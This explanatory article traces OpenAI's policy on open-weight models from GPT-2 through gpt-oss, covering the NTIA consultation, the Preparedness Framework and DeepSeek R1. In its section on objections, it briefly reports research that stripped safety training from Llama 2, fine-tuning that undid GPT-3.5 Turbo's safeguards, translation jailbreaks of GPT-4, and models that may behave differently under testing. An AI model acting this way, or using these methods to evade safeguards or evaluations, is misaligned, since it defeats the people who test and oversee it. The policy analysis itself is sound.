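# OpenAI's shifting policy positions on open-weight models, 2023–2025

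## Open weights and OpenAI's release choices from GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI has changed its position more than once on open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can download, run and modify them. It released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but not those of GPT-3 in 2020. In March 2023, its chief scientist called open-sourcing AI unwise. In January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the "wrong side of history". In August 2025, it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

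People who argue about this record often conflate three questions: whether the law should let other developers publish weights, what safety test a model should pass before anyone publishes it, and what OpenAI chooses to publish. The answers can differ, since a company can defend everyone else's freedom to publish and still withhold its own best models.

### What a developer gives away with the weights

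A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long mathematical formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next word of a text as accurately as it can. The weights then contain everything the network has learned. The full version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had 1.558 billion weights, which fit on an ordinary laptop.

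Anyone who has that file and a short program to run it can use the model offline, on their own hardware, without the developer knowing. They can also study what happens inside the model and fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), for instance to improve its Danish or to stop it from refusing harmful requests.

API access offers much less than open weights. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send text to a model on the developer's servers and receive an answer. The developer keeps the weights, sees the traffic, and can filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model altogether. Monitoring and account bans are system-level safeguards, which operate outside the model, so a person who holds the weights can run it without them.

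Publishing a model's weights also can't be undone, because the developer can't delete copies on other people's machines. Meta faced this problem with LLaMA, a language model it had meant only for approved researchers. The weights leaked online a few weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4. The Verge reported that the leak set off much the same argument about openness as GPT-4 did.

Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights. Programmers use "open source" for software whose source code anyone may read, change and share. Weights are the end product of training, and they alone are not enough to retrace how the developer produced them. Open-source AI therefore also requires the training code and information about the training data. OpenAI's executives seldom make this distinction. They usually use "open source" to mean open weights, and sometimes to mean publishing research in general.

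### The releases, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI first faced the choice of whether to release a model's full weights in February 2019, after training GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. It withheld the full model and published a much smaller one, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

Larger versions followed over the next nine months, in what OpenAI called a staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the experiment, describes the purpose as allowing time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. After releasing the version with 774 million parameters, OpenAI wrote that it expected to publish the full model within a few months, but that misuse of the smaller one, or a research partner's findings,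 could change this. In November it published the full weights and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In the same post, it conceded that it could not know of every threat, and that a motivated group could rebuild such a model without any release.

Outsiders disagreed about whether the caution was worth it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had also chosen a staged release for a model called Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the caution as practice. He argued that if the field ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, it would need precedents for handling dangerous research, and somebody had to create them.

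In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long paper and gave its size, 175 billion parameters, but instead of releasing the weights it offered access only through an API, which was also its first commercial product. In a comment to a US government agency four years later, OpenAI (2024) quoted the reasons it had given at the time. The first was that sales would help to pay for research, safety and policy work. The second was that, because the company could not predict what people would do with its models, "it feels inherently safer to release them via an API", where it could widen access gradually and respond to misuse. It could not have adjusted access in this way after an open release. Since both reasons favoured an API, an outsider cannot tell from the decision alone which of them weighed more.

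OpenAI shared GPT-3's weights outside the company once, when Microsoft, its main investor, obtained an exclusive licence to the model in September 2020. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, complained in public that this was "the opposite of open". Altman answered him in October, in private messages that later became a court exhibit, and Musk advised him to change the company's name. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, Altman wrote that OpenAI could not compete with Google's DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft was the least compromising way to get them. OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, and everyone else would have the API.

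OpenAI continued to release the weights of some models. In 2021 it released those of CLIP, which matches images with text, and in September 2022 those of Whisper, which transcribes speech. It presented Whisper as a foundation for developers to build applications and for researchers to study speech recognition. OpenAI later cited both models as evidence that it still believed in the open-source ecosystem. It sold access to its flagship language models but kept their weights private, while releasing the weights of some of its other models. This division is consistent with a safety policy, since a transcription model is less useful to criminals than a general-purpose model that writes text and code, but it is equally consistent with a business plan.

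When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it again withheld the weights, and this time it withheld the technical description too. The 98-page technical report contained nothing about the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, an omission OpenAI attributed to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*). The GPT-3 paper had included enough detail for a reader with enough money to try to build something similar, but the GPT-4 report gave such a reader very little to start from.

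### Why the company closed its language models

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, said which of the two reasons in that sentence mattered more. He gave three accounts within six weeks, and they are more consistent with one another than the most famous quotation from them suggests.

That quotation comes from an interview with The Verge, published the day after GPT-4's launch. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that anyone who expected AGI to become extremely potent should see that open-sourcing it was a bad idea, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. Mollman noted that, despite this apparent appeal to safety, Sutskever also called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" in the same interview.

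OpenAI's chief scientist gave Fortune a blunter explanation for the secrecy. He said the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment", and OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to copy its work quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe ...'*). He said safety would become a reason to limit such information later, once models could easily do serious harm.

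Sutskever gave the fullest version of this argument in a talk at Stanford, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023). He began with the case for openness, that it prevents a few companies from concentrating power in their own hands. As a counterargument, he asked whether anyone should publish an AI that could, on a single instruction, set up a biological research laboratory by itself, doing the paperwork, renting the space, hiring the technicians and running the experiments. He answered that at low levels of capability "open sourcing is a great thing", but that at some higher level it becomes "obviously irresponsible". He left open to debate where that level lies.

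The host then asked whether this reasoning had really driven OpenAI to close its models, or whether the company had needed Microsoft's cash. Sutskever said capabilities were not yet high enough for safety to be the immediate reason. He said the matter "goes in phases", and that the current phase was about competition but safety would later become the immediate reason. A moment later he addressed the money, explaining that neural networks of this size need very expensive data centres and that donors to a non-profit never get their money back.

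These admissions deserve some weight because Sutskever could easily have cited safety alone, which was the more flattering explanation. But they concern GPT-4 in 2023 and do not establish the company's motives in 2020.

Mollman also raised legal liability as a possible motive. Language models learn from large amounts of internet text, some of it under copyright, and Sutskever did not reply when The Verge asked whether he could rule out pirated material in OpenAI's training data. Fear of lawsuits would explain why a company keeps quiet about its data much better than why it withholds the weights.

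### The evidence from Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, claiming it had abandoned its founding mission. According to The Decoder, his lawyers argued that the secrecy around GPT-4 served commercial interests rather than safety. The suit made much private correspondence public, some of it from before OpenAI released any products.

The best-known item is an email that Sutskever sent on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's public launch. Musk had forwarded a message from a critic, whom The Verge identifies as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, linking to an essay on the dangers of open AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces Sutskever's reply in full. He wrote that the essay was worried about a "hard takeoff", meaning sudden, runaway growth in an AI's abilities. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he explained, publishing everything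 helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. So as AI came closer, Sutskever wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should share in the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

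OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024 to show that Musk had agreed to the change (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans ...*). TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* drew a conclusion less favorable to the company, that openness had mostly been a way to attract staff. The email supports both readings, since it gives a safety reason for closing later and a self-interested reason for staying open in the meantime. The man who said "we were wrong" in 2023 had already planned for a less open company seven years earlier, which makes his statement less of a reversal than it sounds.

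The same archive contains a similar view from Greg Brockman, another co-founder. In an answer he prepared for Wired magazine in March 2016, he said that giving research away was best for now, but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. In January 2018 the researcher Andrej Karpathy, by then at Tesla, made a commercial argument for secrecy. He warned Musk that if OpenAI could not match Google's spending, open research might only help Google "for free", because a company that size could immediately copy any advance.

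By 2022 OpenAI's leaders were discussing openness as a way to hurt a competitor, Stability AI, the British company behind the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion. Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes text messages in which Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and "def not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, replied that OpenAI should bring its technology to as many people as possible, and listed "maintaining lead, reducing competition" among the long-term gains. But she said that rushing out a model within weeks only because Stability was about to publish a similar one was "not in line at all with my motivations".

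On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed the board a plan for OpenAI to build a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He said this would discourage others from publishing similarly capable models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) reproduces four sentences of the email.

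In the email, Altman plainly counted the damage to rivals as a benefit, and he had little reason to invent a competitive motive when writing to his own board. He was also ready to publish weights at GPT-3's level, two years after OpenAI had called an API inherently safer for that model. OpenAI says it learned from years of running the API how people misuse models of this strength, and a company may reasonably relax its caution as it learns, so the change need not have been cynical.

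The email is much weaker evidence of how much this motive mattered. A benefit that an executive mentions to a board is not always the reason for the plan, and the four sentences leave out anything else he told the directors about safety, developers or cost. Murati's messages show that at least one senior colleague cared about the competitive effect and still objected to releasing a model for that reason alone. No one can compare the motive with an actual release, because OpenAI never released the model. ChatGPT came out two months after the email, and the company's next open-weight language model was gpt-oss in 2025.

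The 2022 messages and Sutskever's 2023 remarks suggest that competition gave OpenAI a reason to hold back its best model, which rivals could not yet match, and a reason to give away a weaker one that they nearly could. Caution and generosity alone therefore do not explain all of the company's release choices.

The trial did not decide the question of motive. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it ruled on legal claims such as breach of a charitable trust. Musk was also an awkward champion of openness. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him under cross-examination whether his own company, xAI, had open-sourced its advanced models, he answered, "No, but it will," according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*.

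### The threshold proposal of May 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders also spoke publicly about what the law should require of other developers. On 16 May, Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee and proposed a new agency that would license the development of AI models above a certain level of capability, test those models against safety standards, and revoke the licences of developers who failed to comply.

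Six days later Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published "Governance of superintelligence" on OpenAI's website. They argued that the most powerful future systems would need an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the right to inspect them. But they said companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits.

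This proposal applies Sutskever's Stanford argument that openness is good up to a point and irresponsible beyond it. The three authors did not say where that point lay, but they compared the risks of existing AI systems with those of other internet technologies and reserved the strict regime for far stronger systems. By that standard, a developer could legally have published the weights of a model as capable as GPT-3, and probably one as capable as GPT-4, although OpenAI was not publishing the weights of either.

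Their proposal was less clear about models above the threshold. A licence that required only tests before release would not forbid open weights, but one that obliged a developer to monitor its users, or to withdraw a model after an accident, would in practice do so, because nobody can do either once the weights are public. The post left open which kind of licence would apply, and therefore whether a very capable model could ever have open weights.

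## The position OpenAI set out in 2024

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a public consultation on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, ran the consultation. It published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 21 February 2024 and gave the public until 27 March to reply.

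The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The NTIA asked how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, whether anyone can regain control of published weights, and what the government should do to support or restrict their release. It named the model behind ChatGPT as an example of a closed or highly restricted one, so OpenAI had an interest in the outcome.

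### OpenAI's comment to the NTIA

OpenAI replied on the last day. After recounting the history of GPT-2 and GPT-3, it said it had come to see both open weights and APIs as useful, and that "the best American AI ecosystem will include both". It said open weights helped academics study how models work internally and let people run models on their own devices and adapt them.

OpenAI defended the API by describing a recent case. Together with Microsoft, it had caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and had cut off their access. It rightly argued that it could not have done so if the weights had been public. But it did not estimate how much its models had helped the hackers, or how well the hackers could have managed with the open-weight models other companies had already published, so readers can learn little from the case about how much harm the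 bans prevented.

OpenAI also said that other developers who build a model costing "on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars or more" should assess whether it could cause a catastrophe and, if the risk is high, put safeguards in place before release. It applied this equally to open weights and APIs, but thought developers of cheaper models should not be expected to make such an assessment.

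It gave two reasons for drawing the line there: the most expensive models will probably be the most capable, and their developers can easily afford the tests. If a thorough assessment cost $1 million, for example, it would add 0.2% to the cost of a $500 million model but 20% to that of a $5 million one, which might deter a small company from building the model. OpenAI did not say what should happen for models between these two, such as one costing $50 million.

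Two of its points were specific to open weights. OpenAI said that because people can modify a published model, the developer should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning it to be more harmful. OpenAI also conceded that the developer may be unable to rely on system-level safeguards, but said this mattered little for the time being because even OpenAI's best models were not especially risky.

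For future models whose weights would be dangerous to release, OpenAI proposed making society more resilient to misuse of AI. Operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could get early access to new models to strengthen their cyber-defences. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders better, and health systems could get better at spotting new pathogens. A developer could help by warning the people affected and offering a dangerous model only through an API at first, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until it is fixed. OpenAI thought society would need these defences anyway, because today's most advanced capabilities "will eventually proliferate widely". On this view, keeping weights private mostly gives society time to prepare. OpenAI did not say how to tell when society was ready.

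The company committed itself to very little on what the law should allow. It neither asked for a ban on open weights nor ruled out all regulation. It supported the voluntary approach of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, and asked the government to help develop better tests and keep any policy flexible. It wrote that developers "should" assess expensive models, which could have meant good practice or a future legal duty. Ten months earlier Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, but the comment does not mention licences.

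### How the Preparedness Framework worked

OpenAI recommended that developers use something like its own *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023. The policy concerned catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as anything that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. It covered four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously.

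OpenAI would rate a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area. For biological weapons, a Low model would be no more useful than a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model would give experts meaningful help in making a known weapon. A High model could give someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, enough help to make a weapon, or enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat. A Critical model could help anyone make a known weapon, or do all the engineering itself.

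OpenAI would rate each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. The rating without safeguards would also cover versions OpenAI had fine-tuned for the misuse in question. OpenAI could deploy the model only if the rating with safeguards was Medium or lower in every area. The safeguards could include training the model to refuse requests, removing dangerous material from the training data, or giving access only to trusted customers. The rule was still in force in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) also listed usage monitoring and enforcement among the safeguards.

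OpenAI assessed its own products. Its leadership made the final decision with advice from an internal safety group, and the board could reverse that decision.

### Three invented models

Suppose that three developers follow OpenAI's advice and its deployment rule.

The first developer spends $5 million on a model. OpenAI would not expect this developer to assess its model for catastrophic risks, so the developer can publish the weights or sell access through an API.

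The second developer spends $500 million, and its model is rated Medium. If the model would be rated Medium even without safeguards, the developer can release it through an API or as open weights, though before publishing the weights it should also check that malicious fine-tuning doesn't raise the rating to High. If the model is rated Medium only because of its safeguards, an API release is still fine but an open one is doubtful, since the safeguards may not last. The rating without safeguards therefore matters much more for open weights than for an API.

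The third developer also spends $500 million, but its model is rated High because it could guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. If the developer offers the model through an API, it can train the model to refuse such requests, filter the answers, watch for suspicious users, close their accounts, and limit detailed biology answers to laboratories it has vetted. If new tests then put the risk at Medium, the rule permits release.

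The filters, monitoring and vetting stay on the developer's servers if it publishes the weights instead. Only the trained refusals go with the weights, and they are easy to remove. The NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), cited an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. An OpenAI model stripped in the same way would be back at High, and the rule would forbid its release. The framework also required OpenAI to protect from theft any model that was High without safeguards, which would be pointless if the company then published the weights.

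The developer might still be able to publish the third model. It could remove the dangerous biology from the training data, and this safeguard would remain after publication unless someone later trained the model on that material. Or the developer could wait until DNA screening and other defences were good enough. But the framework's examples of safeguards are all measures a developer applies to a model or its distribution, and OpenAI gave no method for counting society's defences towards a lower rating.

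The same exercise does not explain why OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private. OpenAI told the NTIA that its study of GPT-4 and biological weapons had found no significant extra risk, and that none of its models was rated as especially risky. GPT-4 thus looked much like the second model. OpenAI's reason may have been lesser harms, like the hackers' attacks, or the competition that Sutskever had called the main reason for secrecy in 2023.

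### Objections from both sides

The NTIA received 332 comments. One of the more cautious came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how smarter-than-human AI might cause a catastrophe. MIRI (2024) agreed with OpenAI that existing models were probably not powerful enough to cause one, but it thought the assessments OpenAI relied on could not show that a later model was safe.

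MIRI's main argument was that no one can reliably rule out a capability, even in a finished model. People keep finding ways to get more out of existing models through better prompts, fine-tuning, or software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A model that passes every test may therefore be able to do something dangerous months later. MIRI added that models might learn to recognise a test and behave differently in it, and pointed to an early sign of this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

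It also stressed that no one can take back published weights. The two objections are much stronger together. If OpenAI rates a model Medium and later discovers that it should have been High, it can restrict the API the same day, an option the developer of an open model doesn't have.

OpenAI's best reply is its proposal to test open models against malicious modification, which at least covers known methods. It also admitted that the science of these tests was "nascent", and suggested starting with an API to give users time to discover surprises before the weights were released. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because someone may find a new method after the weights are published. MIRI wanted developers to show with scientific rigour that their tests bring out everything a model can do, but conceded that nobody could yet do this. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out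 open release of any model powerful enough to be worrying until developers can meet it.

MIRI wrote that under OpenAI's framework, and a similar one at Anthropic, it would not be appropriate to publish the weights of sufficiently powerful models. OpenAI had stated the premises but not this conclusion, and had pointed to resilience as a possible way to avoid it.

MIRI raised another objection to thresholds based on resources, which concerned computing power but also applies to money. By its figures, better algorithms halve the computation needed to train an equally capable model about every eight months. If costs fall at the same rate, the $500 million model in the example would cost $250 million after eight months and about $60 million after two years. After roughly four and a half years, another developer could build an equally capable model for $5 million, and OpenAI would no longer expect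 anyone to assess it. OpenAI said that its exemption for cheap models rested on "current evidence" and that policy should adapt, but it proposed no schedule for lowering the threshold. Less than a year later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a strong model for a small fraction of $500 million.

Supporters of openness thought OpenAI and others were exaggerating the difference between open and closed models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group in Washington, argued that the government should consider only marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. It said no one had yet shown that this added risk was substantial. It also cited an experiment in which researchers largely undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on fewer than 100 harmful examples through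 OpenAI's own API. The same method worked on Llama 2, whose weights are public. In another study, researchers got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests 79% of the time by translating them into languages with little training text, such as Zulu.

OpenAI could answer with its story about the hackers. An API may not stop the first attack, but it lets a company notice the attack and respond. The Center for Democracy & Technology accepted this, noting that Microsoft had adjusted its filters after people used its image generator to make fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift, and that the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs had banned the user behind a fake Joe Biden robocall. This ability to respond helps most when the harm is repeated or slow, and it comes too late if a user has already obtained a recipe for a pathogen. The experiments therefore also cast doubt on the API release of the third invented model,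 since its developer would have to show that its safeguards reduced the risk to Medium and kept it there.

The Center for Democracy & Technology also argued for the benefits of open models. Outsiders can audit them more thoroughly than closed models, and the developer of a closed model can suspend an auditor's account. More than 300 researchers had signed a letter complaining that AI companies had already done so. OpenAI agreed that open weights help research, but it did not explain how outsiders could get the same access to its flagship models.

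The Open Source Initiative (2024), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, went furthest, urging the government to encourage open-source AI "to the greatest extent possible". It based its argument on the record of open-source software. According to one study, companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software didn't exist. OpenAI's exemption for cheaper models would give the Initiative much of what it wanted, and even the Initiative acknowledged an "ongoing tension" between openness and safety. But OpenAI would allow a developer to publish one of the most expensive models only after the model had passed the tests, a condition the Initiative did not propose.

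Some replies also questioned the motives of closed developers. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned the NTIA about claims of risk from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition". The spending threshold is some evidence against that suspicion in OpenAI's case, because it would have spared start-ups and put the burden on OpenAI and its richest competitors. However, some of those competitors published weights and would have faced the additional tests for modification.

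### The NTIA's conclusion

In its report of 30 July 2024, the NTIA considered restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness, and chose monitoring. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the added risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits.

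The NTIA wanted officials to get early warning by studying the best closed models and measuring how long open ones took to match them. It called this delay the "policymaking runway". A restriction works only if it comes before a capability appears in an open model, so a government that waits for proof of harm may get it too late. The NTIA acknowledged this problem but thought that restricting weights immediately would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence it needed.

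The NTIA's recommendations were close to what OpenAI had asked for. Both wanted better tests and flexible policy, and both expected some protection to come from outside the model, such as controls on dangerous materials. But the NTIA was more willing to use the law. It suggested compulsory audits where appropriate and did not rule out licences or limits on publication. It was also wary of relying on a single number to identify dangerous models. Meta's Llama 3 8B had already beaten the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests, although it had too few parameters to count as a dual-use foundation model under the executive order. Many other organisations had also recommended an approach based on evidence and marginal risk, so the agreement doesn't show that OpenAI persuaded the agency.

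### Weight security and the contest with China

On 3 May, between the comment and the NTIA's report, OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), a post proposing six measures to protect model weights from thieves. OpenAI said these thieves were sophisticated and had strategic aims. One measure was to build chips that could keep weights encrypted until use, so that only authorised hardware could run them. Others included disconnecting sensitive systems from the internet and requiring two people for sensitive operations in data centres.

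This is compatible with the March comment, since OpenAI did not propose that every developer adopt the measures, but the emphasis was very different. In March OpenAI had praised open weights for letting people run models on their own devices, whereas in May it wrote that "nearly all of the societal utility of model weights stems from their online use". "Online use" meant services such as ChatGPT and the training of new models on OpenAI's own servers.

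Altman addressed the international side in a Washington Post article on 25 July. He called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and set out steps to help a democratic form of AI prevail over an authoritarian one (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*). In an interview with Axios, he called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" and complained that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough (Axios, 2024, *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*).

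OpenAI's chief executive was already presenting AI policy as a contest between political systems six months before DeepSeek's success made Chinese open-weight models a major issue in Washington. That view can support either withholding or releasing model weights. A government that fears China may want to keep the weights of the best American models secret so that Chinese companies can't copy them, or to spread American models around the world so that other countries don't build on Chinese ones.

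## "Wrong side of history" and the AI Action Plan submission

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI had launched a reasoning model, o1, four months earlier, but kept the weights private and showed users only a summary of the steps. DeepSeek (2025) said R1 performed on a par with o1, and released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell it. DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers, a technique called distillation, and invited others to do the same.

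DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source", but it did not publish the training data, so by the stricter definition R1 was an open-weight model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical paper, explains the training method. The engineers first trained an earlier language model, V3, on thousands of examples of clear, conversational reasoning. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. After another round of training on selected answers, they used more reinforcement learning to make the model helpful and harmless. A competitor could learn far more from this paper than from OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

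R1 was also cheap to use. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output through its API, and VentureBeat put the price of o1 at $60, about 27 times as much.

The most quoted number was the cost of training V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put it at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Gregory Allen explained in testimony to Congress that this covered only the final, successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. It also leaves out the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

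The figure was only a lower bound, but it raised a problem for the spending threshold OpenAI had proposed to the NTIA ten months earlier. If only the final training run counts, DeepSeek's model fell below the threshold, and OpenAI would not have expected DeepSeek to test it for catastrophic risks, even though it rivalled OpenAI's own.

### Why R1 put pressure on OpenAI

Nvidia's shares fell 18% on 27 January, wiping out $589 billion of market value, according to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. DeepSeek's free app replaced ChatGPT at the top of the American download charts. OpenAI was asking Washington to support enormous investment in data centres. BNN Bloomberg (2025) noted that DeepSeek's low costs complicated this request, but that the fear of China it stirred up also helped OpenAI's case.

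OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had copied from it. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI had previously given the risk of Chinese companies exploiting its technology as one reason for not publishing weights. If Sacks was right, DeepSeek had exploited that technology to some extent without the weights, by collecting the models' answers. That weakens OpenAI's reason but doesn't eliminate it, because a competitor that downloads the weights gets the whole model and doesn't have to imitate it.

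### What Altman said on Reddit

On 31 January, Altman and five colleagues took questions on Reddit about the new reasoning model o3-mini and the future of AI. One user asked, "Would you consider releasing some model weights, and publishing some research?" In a reply reproduced in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"* (Sherrer, 2025), Altman said yes, they were discussing it. He wrote, "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here", and said OpenAI needed "to figure out a different open source strategy". He added that "not everyone at openai shares this view" and that it was not the company's highest priority at the time.

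The second half of the answer got less attention. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) quoted the qualifications, but its headline presented Altman's personal opinion about the past as a statement about what the company needed to do. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, wrote in the same discussion that the company was considering releasing more weights, and added, "No final decisions yet though!" When another user asked about publishing models that were no longer state of the art, Weil said OpenAI would "definitely think about doing more of this", according to Tangermann in *Sam Altman Regrets Ditching Open Source*.

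The exchange concerned OpenAI's own releases. Neither the user nor Altman raised the question of what the law should allow. He therefore did not retract his 2023 proposal to license the most capable models or the company's 2024 advice on testing them. People who quote the remark as a change in his views on regulation are inferring something he did not say.

Altman also didn't explain what OpenAI had got wrong. He may have meant that it had overestimated the danger of open weights, treated researchers and developers unfairly, or chosen a losing business strategy. His other answers that day suggest that he was thinking about competition. He called DeepSeek's model very good and predicted that OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". He also promised to show users more of the reasoning of OpenAI's models, with "credit to r1 for updating us". He later told reporters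 that Chinese developments, including DeepSeek's models, had influenced OpenAI's decisions, according to Asianet Newsable. But he had proposed an open-weight model to his board in October 2022, so DeepSeek at most revived an idea OpenAI already had.

### The submission of March 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office. In February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited proposals for a new AI Action Plan. OpenAI submitted a 15-page response on 13 March, signed by its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane. Lehane (2025) asked for relief from state AI laws, new export rules, freedom to train on copyrighted works, support for data centres and power lines, and faster government adoption of AI.

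The chapter on exports includes a few sentences about open models. OpenAI left them out when it summarised its proposals on its website the same day.

The export chapter started from the "AI diffusion rule", which the Biden administration had issued in January and which divided the world into three tiers. According to MeriTalk, the rule exempted 18 allies, capped chip sales to about 120 other countries, and cut off China and other countries of concern. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but move many more countries into the first. The aim was for America to be "winning diffusion", with as much of the world as possible building on American technology.

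Lehane wrote that making open models readily available to developers abroad would strengthen America's advantage. He called open versus closed "a false choice" because the country needed both. He also wrote that controls on model weights, "if any", should balance protecting American intellectual property against getting other countries to use American models instead of Chinese ones.

The words "if any" were the closest OpenAI came to taking a position on whether the law should let developers publish weights. It neither requested nor opposed controls. The diffusion rule already favoured publication. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the weights of an advanced model trained on American-controlled hardware fell under export controls unless the developer made them public. OpenAI did not ask the government to keep that exemption or to close it.

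Meta was much clearer than OpenAI. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that Meta spent most of its submission defending open models, and warned that export controls on them would take America out of the race and let companies like DeepSeek set the standard. Meta had more to lose from such controls because it published the weights of its best models and OpenAI didn't.

### What changed between the two documents

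OpenAI still thought America needed both open and closed models, and still preferred government testing to be voluntary. It had praised the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Lehane now suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single point of contact for AI companies.

But he attached a new condition, that companies taking part would get protection from state laws on the security of frontier models, such as SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers of very expensive models to assess them for catastrophic risks. OpenAI had told the NTIA that developers should do this anyway, so its objection was to a state requiring it. Axios (2025), which interviewed Lehane that week, contrasted this position with Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023.

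The 2025 submission's largest omission was the safety test for open weights. It left out OpenAI's earlier advice to test for malicious modification and its idea of making society more resilient before a dangerous release. Lehane mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons and asked for technical standards for safeguarding frontier models, but did not connect any of this with publishing weights.

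That silence may reflect a different question and audience rather than a change in OpenAI's views. The NTIA had asked specifically about open weights, while the White House wanted ideas on all of AI policy and had made clear that it disliked talk of safety.

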